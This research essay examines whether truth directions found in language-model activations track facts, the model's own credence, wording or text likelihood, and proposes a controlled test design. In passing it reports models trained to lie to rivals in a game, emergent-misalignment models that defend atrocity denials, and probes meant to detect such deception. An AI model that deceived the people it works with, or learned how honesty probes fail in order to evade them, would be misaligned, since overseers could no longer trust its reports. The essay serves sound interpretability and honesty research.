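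Stated confidence is also sensitive to how the request is framed, as Ghosh and colleagues note. When the prompt simply asks for a percentage, chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly the highest possible rating more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). On the same questions, probes of their activations have an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence is near chance. This gap is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because a weak result from one format is little evidence about stated confidence in general. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the same size range, reached an AUROC of 0.65 when Kumaran and colleagues had it choose among ten described classes after answering.

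Model size may also matter. The wording of Llama 3.1 70B followed semantic entropy more closely than that of the 8B version, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.34 respectively. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds for models larger than the ones they tested.

Even without these differences, both conclusions could be true of one model. Stated confidence can depend on an inner evaluation that is a poor guide to accuracy. If stated confidence correlates with the evaluation at 0.95, and the evaluation correlates with accuracy at 0.35, then stated confidence will correlate with accuracy at only about 0.33 (assuming the evaluation is the only link). Intervening on the evaluation would reliably change stated confidence, as it did in Gemma, while a probe trained on accuracy would find a different signal, as it did in Qwen.

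*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This held in four models without written reasoning and later in four reasoning models. Inside the network, the parts of the signal that tracked this decision and correctness were nearly at right angles, though this cosine evidence has the same limits as before. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for verbal confidence changed how often it abstained, which is better evidence because it shows an effect on behaviour.

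This reading fits the results from Gemma 3. Kumaran and colleagues could raise and lower the ratings with a direction built only from correct answers, so part of what determines a rating varies even when correctness doesn't. The reading also explains why the ratings can contain so much information beyond token probabilities without being more accurate. A model's readiness to stand by an answer may be close to what we would call its credence, or it may be a tendency to commit to certain kinds of answer.

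So stated confidence is connected to something inside the model, but only loosely to accuracy, and researchers can change it without changing what the model knows. A direction found by contrasting confident and doubtful statements is therefore a poor candidate for an honesty direction unless someone shows that it tracks the model's inner evaluation as well as its output. The two might differ when a model is instructed to sound sure or unsure, as in Miao and Ungar's work. Kumaran and colleagues did not test such instructions, so their results leave open whether the instructions would change the signal at the line break or only the final step that turns it into a rating. If only the final step changed, the model would state a confidence that differs from its own evaluation of the answer.

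## Whether the inner signal follows the facts or what the model takes to be the facts

Researchers can tell whether a direction tracks truth or the model's credence only where the two differ, such as when the model holds a false belief or has never come across the subject.

A network learns about the world only from its training text and its prompt, so no direction inside it can track a fact that left no trace in either. But its activations may contain evidence that its answers don't reflect. For example, a model that repeats the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia may also have trained on atlases that list Canberra. A direction might then separate the right answer from the wrong one even though the model gives the wrong one.

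| Case | If the direction tracks truth | If it tracks the model's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a misleading article to the prompt | No change | Moves towards what the article claims |
| Further training teaches the model a false claim | The claim still scores low | The claim's score rises |
| The model knows nothing about the subject | True and false claims still separate | They get similar scores |
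| The model believes a popular myth | The myth scores low | The myth scores high |

### Forecasts of events the model can't look up

Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned to forecast events. One question was which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence (Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts included several news articles. The model reasoned about them, gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it stated averaged about 50%.

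A probe on the model's activations had a calibration error of 0.044 on 3,020 forecasts, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Most of the difference comes from confident answers. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, 44%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence comes more from how it reports its accuracy than from a lack of internal information about it.

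The probe was trained to predict whether each forecast would turn out correct, so the training itself favors good calibration. Replacing every stated 0.93 with 0.70 and every 0.75 with 0.44 would also improve calibration, without using the activations. The probe was also no better than stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758 respectively. So when the model states 0.93 and the probe gives 0.70, the model's credence may be 0.70 and it exaggerates, or its credence may be 0.93 and the probe has learned to discount it.

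In the same paper's test on competition mathematics, recalibrating the stated confidence of a model whose training had already rewarded calibration brought its calibration error to 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. But the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure (0.929 against 0.865), so in mathematics it captured information that the others lacked.

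Sarfati and colleagues also changed the evidence in the forecasting prompts. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons, and added a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet to 489 questions. Both edits should affect a forecaster's credence, although they don't affect what happens in the world. Across all 1,792 cases, the change in a probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time.

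The model's written reasoning tracked changes in the forecast less closely than the probe's score did. The rank correlation between how much the text changed and how much the forecast changed was only 0.22, though this figure covers only the removed articles and so isn't strictly comparable. Of the 460 removals that changed the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, 107 changed the reasoning no more than rerunning the same prompt would. In those 107 cases, the probe's score still moved by 0.065 on average, usually in the same direction as the forecast.

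These results suggest that the direction does not track the outcome itself, because the probe's score changed when only the evidence changed. The case would be stronger if the correlation covered only the misleading articles. In 81% of those questions the model adopted the article's claim and openly cited it, so its opinion clearly changed. But the stated probability and the probe's score both concern whatever answer the model currently gives. If an article makes the model switch answers and it is equally sure of both, neither number has to change.

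The results also don't establish that the probe tracks credence. A forecast without its best source is more often wrong, and a probe trained on correctness can learn this pattern directly. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only about 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles contain a clear candidate. Consistent with this, probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, reached an AUROC of about 0.76.

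### False beliefs that researchers induce

Researchers can also create a difference between truth and belief by getting a model to assert false statements and then checking whether a truth direction moves. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* does this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The test statements are false today, but the character would have believed them, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The paper uses three methods, the simplest of which is a prompt that describes the character. Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

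For comparison, the study includes models with emergent misalignment. These models were trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, and then behaved badly in many other areas. The test statements for these models include denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of people who committed them.

The probe scores are scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table shows how far training moved the false statements towards "true", how often the model defended a false claim when challenged, and how often it relied on the claim in later reasoning.

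| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers retrained the probes behind these scores on each altered model because training can rotate the truth direction. After emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58. When they used the original probe, the rise after emergent misalignment was the same or larger. They also confirmed with the original probe that character training raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed, but they did not confirm their finding that it lowered the scores of modern truths the character would have rejected.

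When a prompt only told the model to play a character, the original probe gave the falsehoods that the character believed almost the same scores as other falsehoods on the same topics. This result rules out a direction that simply follows what the model says. It doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or the model's credence, because the instruction is no evidence for the character's claims and should change neither.

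Emergent misalignment is more informative, because the models' behaviour suggests that they may have come to accept the false claims. If the probe tracked only truth, the scores should have stayed at 0, but they rose by 0.28, which left them still much closer to "false" than to "true". The models' credence might have changed only a little, or the probe might combine truth with belief. The behaviour is also an imperfect sign of belief. The misaligned Llama model defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so willingness to defend a claim must depend on something besides how strongly the model believes it.

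Among the falsehoods that the characters believed, the model had about a 7% chance of defending an individual claim whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and a 27% chance if the score was one standard deviation above. All these claims are false, so differences in truth value can't explain the pattern. Differences in plausibility might explain it, but the relation also held when the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself.

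The paper warns that its probes might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. This is a serious concern for the falsehoods that a character believed, because they sound plausible, unlike "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". It also applies to emergent misalignment, because a model that has become more prone to writing texts that deny atrocities will also assign them a higher probability. This is true even though the model did not simply memorise such texts, since its training examples were about medicine.

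In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what a model learns about the world instead of the character it plays. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 invented news articles, research papers and other documents. The sets cover the same tasks but differ in the main motive of people who use AI assistants: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests, or just getting the task done. For example, researchers in one set use AI literature reviews to help their colleagues, while in another they use them to omit contrary evidence and mislead funders.

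Kumar and colleagues fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations together with their negations. They applied it unchanged to the trained copies. In each copy's activations, claims about its own world lay further towards "true" than claims about the other three worlds, and this effect was robust to negation.

This design has an advantage over the role-play study. Every claim has the same wording and truth value in all four copies, so a direction that tracked only the facts would give it about the same score in each. The data used to find the direction also included no labelled statements about AI users. The copies also acted on what they had learned. In a game where a model can send some of its $10 to a partner, who may return part of the proceeds, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of exploitation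 and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The copy trained on helpful users sent the person about $4.30.

However, training a model on twelve thousand documents that assert a claim also makes sentences asserting it more likely as text, so the direction could be tracking likely text rather than credence. Testing negated claims helps to rule this out, but less than it does with statements about cities, where a false negation is still likely text. For a model trained on reports of exploitative users, "Most users do not exploit others" presumably has both low credence and low likelihood as text, so a direction tracking either one could respond to it in the same way.

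The two studies are consistent if the direction tracks credence. Readings along a fixed direction shifted with the documents but hardly at all with the prompt to play Darwin. The documents present their claims as established findings, and a model normally learns facts from training text of this kind, whereas the prompt provides no evidence about physics.

### Facts the model never learned

A model may also have learned nothing about whether a statement is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that factual labels are therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging it. A probe with only two classes will still classify the statement as true or false.

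They define three classes by how much support the model's own knowledge K gives to a claim A and to its negation:

- The claim is true to the model if P(A | K) ≥ ζ.
- It is false to the model if P(not A | K) ≥ ξ.
- It is neither if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds.

If both thresholds are 0.8, a claim with a probability of 0.9 counts as true, while one with 0.6 for it and 0.4 against it counts as neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a separate probe to pick out each class and combined the three outputs. Their method checks every token for the signal, not just the last one. It can also return several labels when no single label is clearly right, so that the set includes the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

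In tests of 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one line, and the signal for "neither" differed from both. This matters because a single credence can't express every kind of uncertainty. A model should have a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, even though it knows all there is to know about the toss. It might also have a credence of 0.5 in a claim about a town it has never heard of, because it knows nothing about the town. A separate signal for missing knowledge could distinguish these cases.

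The statements in the third class use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Nobody can know where Staakess is, so these statements don't separate the model's ignorance from the absence of any fact to know. A probe could also recognise them by their strange words alone. The labels of the other two classes are still factual, so if the training data include a statement about Bissau, its label depends on where the city is, even if the model doesn't know. Real towns that the model has never learned about would make a better test, because claims about them are true or false even though the model can't judge them.

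Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared sets of real facts that a model has learned to different degrees. Each pair of statements differs in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one statement's activations from the other's removes most of what they share, and the main direction of these differences serves as a single truth axis. Vicidomini compared this axis with a full linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B. To estimate how much of one set, CounterFact, the model had learned, Vicidomini had it complete 200 sentences, and it gave the right ending for 64 (32%).

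| Statements | Single axis (AUROC) | Full probe (AUROC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs, CounterFact mixed with common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model has less knowledge. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because the difference grows by only 0.011 and the first set has just 45 pairs. Vicidomini attributes the much larger difference in the last row to mixing different kinds of material rather than to a lack of knowledge.

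For the choice between truth and credence, the fall within each column matters more. Both the axis and the probe separated true from false statements less well when the model knew fewer of the facts. We can work out roughly what to expect if they depend on the model's knowledge. Suppose a direction ranks every statement correctly for the 32% of facts that the model knows, and gives all other statements the same middling score. A true statement that the model knows then outranks every false one. A true statement that it doesn't know outranks the 32% of false statements that the model can reject and ties with the rest, so

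AUROC = 0.32 + 0.68 × (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5) = 0.77

The single axis scored close to this, at 0.79, and the full probe scored 0.85. The full probe's extra accuracy might mean that the model recognises some facts it doesn't produce, because the completion test counts a right answer worded differently as a failure. The probe may also use other differences between the true and false endings, such as how well they suit the sentence.

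### What the origin of truth directions predicts about popular errors

If most of a model's training text repeats an error, the model may well treat the error as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* partly explains what a truth direction would do in that case, because it shows how its small networks compute the signal. Each toy text contains two claims that each pair a subject with an attribute, and ρ is the probability that both attributes are correct rather than random. If ρ is 0.8 and there are many possible attributes, a network that ignores the first claim can do no better than always give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8. A network that uses the first claim to work out whether the text is reliable can give that attribute a probability of nearly 1 in reliable texts and nearly 0 in the rest, which lowers its average loss by about 0.72 bits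 per text.

The networks first memorise which attribute goes with each subject. Much later in training, they begin to compare the attribute in the input with the one they have memorised. Part of the activation cancels out when the two match, so a mismatch leaves a larger remainder. The network's normalisation step then turns this difference in size into one that a linear probe can detect.

The signal therefore measures whether a text agrees with what the network has memorised. The paper defines "truth" in its toy world as whichever attribute appears most often with a subject in the training data. If 80% of the training texts that name Australia's capital gave Sydney, such a network would memorise Sydney. Its truth direction would then follow what the model takes to be the facts and score "Canberra" as false.

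This is an inference from the mechanism, because errors in the toy world are random and the most frequent attribute is therefore always the correct one. In real text, people make the same mistakes, but a network might still learn to discount them. Suppose 60 texts name Sydney as Australia's capital and 40 name Canberra, but most of the 60 contain other mistakes and few of the 40 do. A network that tracks reliability could predict text best by learning that reliable texts name Canberra. Its truth direction might then score "Sydney" as false even though it is the more common answer.

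How well this works depends on how strongly errors cluster in real text. The paper measures clustering in a collection of news articles, where two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a meeting didn't take place would contain a "false" event, so the figure is weak evidence about whether factual mistakes cluster.

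An experiment with Llama-3-8B provides better support. The model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct attribute after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations of true and false statements to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again. This suggests that the direction affects how much the model relies on its memory, whether or not that memory is accurate.

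### Answers to questions that invite a myth

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the evidence that most favours the truth view. It covers 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, tested mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question comes with right and wrong answers, and probes trained to separate them had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. The next table compares the AUROCs of two signals in Qwen2-7B. One is P(True), the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is true. The other is an inner signal, which measures how close an answer's activation is to the average activation for right answers compared with the average for wrong ones.

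| Questions | P(True) | Inner signal |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Three sets of ordinary questions and claims | 0.93–0.95 | 0.91–0.97 |

The inner signal and the measure based on the model's output work about equally well on ordinary questions, but only the inner signal works on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently asserts the wrong answers, so the output-based measure "encodes the belief rather than its correctness". If they are right, the activations separate true from false even where the model's belief is wrong, as the truth view requires.

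If the model believed every myth, though, P(True) would rank the wrong answers above the right ones and the AUROC would be close to 0. An AUROC of 0.48 means that P(True) ranked the right answer higher about half the time. The model may believe some of the myths and reject others, or P(True) may be a poor measure of its credence on these questions. The training data also contain plenty of text that debunks popular myths, so a model might disbelieve a myth and still give the familiar answer. The inner signal could then reflect an accurate belief.

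The probes also transferred badly. Those trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other question sets. If they had found a direction for truth, it should have worked on ordinary science questions, which are easier. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are well-known myths, and the probes may have learned to recognise myths instead of falsehoods in general. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and a probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen. However, the paraphrase result doesn't rule out myth recognition, because the paraphrases express the same myths.

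Training on several question sets together raised transfer to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five chat models tested. Those figures come from ordinary questions, where the model's beliefs are mostly true, so we can't tell from them whether the improved direction would classify a myth as false when the model believes it.

Cho and colleagues also used the direction for steering. Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56% of 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions incorrectly. Steering against the direction raised this to 61% and steering along it lowered it to 52%, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points and a direction orthogonal to the probe's by 0.3, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations alone. Across six models, the gap ranged from 2.8 to 10 points.

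The extra correct answers after steering don't prove that the direction represents truth. Steering adds the same vector whatever the question, so the vector contains no information about whether a particular answer is right. The facts behind those extra correct answers must already have been in the model. Steering might make the model follow reliable texts, as the toy account suggests. It might also make the model generally more sceptical, which would reduce errors on questions written to invite myths without giving it any new information.

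The result doesn't clearly favour credence either. If the direction represented how strongly the model believes the answer it is writing, steering along it should make the model more confident in the myths it believes as well as the facts, which alone would not reduce errors. Steering therefore shows that the direction affects which answers the model gives, but gives little evidence about whether it tracks truth or credence.

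### How the kinds of evidence compare

The results appear to conflict. For fictional worlds, the direction moved with what the model had learned, but for myths it separated right answers from wrong ones that the model often gave. I think the main reason is the source of the training labels. Cho and colleagues trained their probes on labels marking which TruthfulQA answers were right, so the probes could learn the difference between facts and myths. Kumar and colleagues fitted their direction on cities and translations, so none of their labels could correct what the model had learned about AI users.

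The fictional worlds are therefore the better test. If a researcher trains a probe on the facts in some area and the probe then agrees with those facts, this shows little about what the model believes. A direction fixed in advance doesn't have this problem. The score of Tran's frozen probe rose on answers that stayed wrong, which also fits the view that such a direction doesn't simply follow the facts, although that result failed to replicate in several models.

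The forecasts and the missing facts are less decisive, because the model has no firm false belief in those cases. They do show that an inner signal depends on the information the model has, but any readout would, even one that estimated the truth as well as that information allows. The forecast probes also learned from labels for the same kind of question, as Cho and colleagues' probes did, so their good calibration could reflect the labels more than the model's opinion.

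The evidence suggests that a truth direction fixed in advance follows what the model takes to be the facts more than the facts themselves. I am only moderately confident in this, because it rests mainly on one study of implanted claims and on the partial shifts under emergent misalignment. Text likelihood may be a more serious rival explanation than truth. Marks and Tegmark addressed it for simple facts with their likely-text control. But training that gives a model a new belief also makes the model more likely to write sentences that express it, so belief and likelihood are hardest to separate in the studies that best separate belief from truth.

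## How to test which quantity a direction tracks

An experiment can tell truth, credence, wording and text likelihood apart by varying each one while holding the other three fixed. Sets of easy facts don't allow this, so researchers need to add questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives high credence to the true claim that Canada's capital is Ottawa and to the false claim that Australia's is Sydney. Each belief gives four statements.

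| Statement | True? | Believed? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ottawa is not the capital of Canada. | No | No | Yes |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada. | No | No | No |
| Toronto is not the capital of Canada. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | Yes | No | Yes |
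| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Yes | No | No |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia. | No | Yes | No |

The last column is based on the assumption that a sentence containing the pairing the model expects is likely even with "not" in it. Every combination of truth, belief and likelihood then occurs exactly once. Writing each statement in a firm and a hedged version gives sixteen statements, which cover every combination of the four properties. A direction that tracks only truth will have the same average score on believed and doubted statements, on likely and unlikely ones, and on firm and hedged ones. The effect of the word "not" also cancels out, because it appears in half the statements in each of these groups.

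### Measuring credence and finding errors

Researchers first have to measure the model's credence in each statement without using the direction they want to test. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does this by showing the model only the question and its final answer in a new conversation, because a model told to answer falsely may rate its answer as unlikely because of that instruction. The model rates the probability that the answer is correct on a ten-category scale, and a separate prompt yields P(True). It also helps to measure the model's credence in each statement's negation and drop the question if the two credences don't add up to about 1.

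Confident errors and doubted truths are harder to find. The closest existing design is in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026). Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each. The model then judged in a separate turn whether each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was either at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. From 5,549 mathematics questions and 17,856 film questions, this left between 362 and 2,775 questions per model and subject, including between 249 and 2,146 answers that the model misjudged.

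If most of the model's errors are about events after its training data ends, a direction could separate right from wrong answers by detecting a recent year in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds obscure older facts, which the model also gets wrong even though they were probably in its training data.

When confident errors are rare, even a good measure of credence can mislead. Suppose a model believes 30 of 1,000 false statements and doubts the other 970, and the measure misclassifies 3% of statements at random. It will label as believed about 29 of the 30 falsehoods the model believes and about 29 of the 970 it doubts. If the group labeled as doubted truths is equally mixed, a direction that tracks credence perfectly will seem to track truth and credence equally. Requiring two measures with independent errors to agree would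 reduce the 29 mislabeled falsehoods to about one.

Mistakes in the answer key bias the result the other way. If the key marks a true statement as false and the model believes the statement, the model's belief will look like a confident error. A truth direction will score the statement highly, which makes the direction look more like a credence direction.

### Hedging without changing the claim

Hedging a claim by putting "perhaps" in front of it can change what the sentence asserts. On one reading, "Perhaps Sydney is the capital of Australia" means only that, for all the speaker knows, it might be, so someone who has no idea can say this truly even though Sydney is not the capital. If a direction scores this sentence higher than "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it may be responding to the hedged wording or tracking the truth of the weaker claim. The model's credence in the two claims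 can also differ, since a model with a credence of 0.05 that Sydney is the capital may have a much higher credence that it might be.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) draws on linguistics to distinguish several kinds of marker. Some hedges weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim. Others change the claim itself by weakening membership of a category, as in "a whale is sort of a fish". Confident wording can also change the claim. "Know" and "realize" presuppose that what follows is true, but "believe" doesn't, so a speaker who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia says something true with "I believe that Sydney is the capital" and something false with "I know that Sydney is the capital". "According to Wikipedia" adds a claim about a source, which may also change the model's credence.

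A safer method is to express the confidence in a separate sentence and leave the claim alone:

- "I'm certain about this one. Sydney is the capital of Australia."
- "This is only a guess. Sydney is the capital of Australia."

Researchers can then read the activation at the final full stop. The second sentence has the same words and the same truth value in both versions, but the model may treat "only a guess" as evidence that the claim is wrong. Researchers should therefore measure the model's credence again with the first sentence included. Otherwise they could mistake a change in credence for an effect of wording.

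They should also record the average log-probability of the claim's tokens, because negation balances likelihood only roughly.

### Freezing the direction

Researchers should fit the direction on questions not used in the test, then keep its weights and constant fixed while scoring the test statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 paper, shows how both the training examples and refitting can give misleading results.

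*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. The true answer and the required answer are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so training labels from ally games alone can't determine which of the two a probe has learned.

One version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to give rivals the false answer every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, so it ranked those conversations almost perfectly backwards. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true bit, using the same activations. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have wrongly concluded that the model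 had hidden or lost the truth, when its activations still contained it.

The paper recommends training on both kinds of conversation to separate the two labels, and reporting results for one frozen direction alongside those for refitted probes. Across 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes had an AUROC of 1.000 with allies, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

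The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and the paper has no comparison with equal numbers. Some of the gain may come from the extra examples rather than from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model believes.

If a frozen direction fails in a new setting, the information may still be present in a form that the direction doesn't pick up. In a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit, a direction frozen from the original game fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

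### The regression

Once the frozen direction has scored every test statement, a regression estimates how much each property contributes:

score = β₀ + β_T·T + β_C·c + β_W·W + β_L·L + error

Here T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, c is the model's measured credence, W is the confidence the wording expresses (from 0 to 1), and L is the text likelihood. Each coefficient gives the change in the score when one property changes and the others stay the same.

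| Result | What the direction probably tracks |
|---|---|
| Only β_T is large | Truth, through evidence in the activations that the model's judgements don't reflect |
| Only β_C is large | The model's credence |
| β_T and β_C are both large | A mixture of truth and credence, or credence that the researchers measured badly |
| Only β_W is large | How firm the wording is |
| β_W is positive and β_C equally negative | The gap between wording and credence |
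| Only β_L is large | Text likelihood |
| No coefficient is large | Something specific to the direction's training data |

The following mean scores are invented. They average over wording and likelihood.

| | True | False | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Doubted | −1.7 | −2.0 | −1.85 |
| Average | 0.15 | −0.1 | |

The credence effect is 1.9 − (−1.85) = 3.75, and the truth effect is 0.15 − (−0.1) = 0.25, so the direction tracks the model's beliefs much more than the facts. A test on easy facts alone would include only two of the four groups, with means of 2.0 and −2.0. Their difference of 4.0 is the sum of the two effects, so the test could not show how much comes from each.

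Even the 0.25 may not be an effect of truth, because the table treats belief as yes or no. Suppose the model gives believed and doubted statements credences of 0.97 and 0.03 when it is right, but 0.90 and 0.10 when it is wrong. A direction whose score is four times the credence would separate believed from doubted statements by 3.76 when the model is right and 3.20 when it is wrong. The yes-or-no analysis would then find a truth effect of (3.76 − 3.20) / 2 = 0.28, even though the direction doesn't track truth. The regression avoids this by using the credence itself.

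Rare errors also make the estimates less certain. Suppose there are 1,000 independent statements, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.

| Believed truths and doubted falsehoods | Confident errors and doubted truths | 95% interval for the truth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of each | 250 of each | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| 470 of each | 30 of each | −0.01 to 0.51 |

In the second row, truth and belief have a correlation of 0.88. The variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − 0.88²), is about 4.4, so the variance of each estimated effect is 4.4 times what it would be if truth and belief were uncorrelated. In practice the intervals would be wider still, because statements about the same question aren't independent. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) calculated variance inflation factors for their own predictors in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*,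 and all were below 1.6.

### What happened when truth and self-judgement disagreed

Lu's experiment covers two of the four factors, truth and the model's judgement of its answers. It used four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu fitted directions on mathematics and tested them on questions about films, then did the reverse. The most informative cases are wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected. In these cases, a truth direction should rank the right answers above the wrong ones, and a credence direction should do the opposite.

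Lu fitted one set of directions by subtracting the average activation of incorrect answers from that of correct ones, without using the model's judgements. In all eight tests, the directions still followed those judgements, ranking errors the model endorsed above truths it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu separated the two effects by the same averaging as in the invented example. The judgement direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. When judgement and correctness disagreed, the judgement direction detected endorsement with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction detected correctness with AUROCs from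 0.17 to 0.44. The judgement direction kept its advantage in all eight tests after Lu adjusted for text likelihood and length. The pattern also held on exam questions and on TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths.

The correctness direction's AUROCs are strange, since a direction unrelated to truth should score about 0.5. Errors in measuring credence could explain this. The judgements used to fit the directions came from one form of question, so some answers may be in the wrong group. If so, the correctness direction would contain some of the credence signal and would tend to rank endorsed errors above rejected truths.

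These results strengthen the case that directions which transfer between subjects track what the model takes to be true. They are stronger evidence than the experiments with invented worlds because Lu adjusted for text likelihood. But Lu notes that the judgements may reflect the model's commitment to an answer as well as its assessment of it. The sample is also limited to questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time and whose answers it judges confidently.

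### Question difficulty

A direction can also seem to track credence when it only separates easy questions from hard ones. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written an answer. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, and one trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. Such a probe may detect obscure subjects without tracking how strongly the model believes a particular answer.

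Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, adding activations from early in a model's reasoning to question difficulty only slightly improved predictions of correctness. But the activations also separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

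The four-factor design allows the same comparison because each question has both believed and doubted statements. In the invented example, believed statements score 4.0 higher than doubted ones on questions the model gets right, and 3.5 higher on questions it gets wrong. The average of these differences, 3.75, is the credence effect, and half the gap between them, 0.25, is the truth effect. Anything that raises all the scores for a question equally cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

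The answers may still contain clues, such as how famous a city is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text does at least as well as probes of the activations. In the paper's test, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Each wrong position is the right answer to another problem, so a classifier given only the proposed answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With capitals, researchers could use each city as the right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. A classifier trained only on the words, like Garg's, would show whether any clues remain.

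### Whether behaviour follows the signal

A direction may track credence well without the model using it. To test this, researchers can let the model choose between answering and abstaining under stated rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scheme with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. For a model with credence p in its answer, the expected score from answering is

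p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the model's credence p is greater than the threshold t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3, so the break-even credence is 0.75. (The preprint gives the penalty as 2, which would put the break-even credence at two-thirds.) A model with a credence of 0.8 should answer when t is 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9. If the direction represents the credence behind this decision, steering along it should make the model keep answering at higher thresholds.

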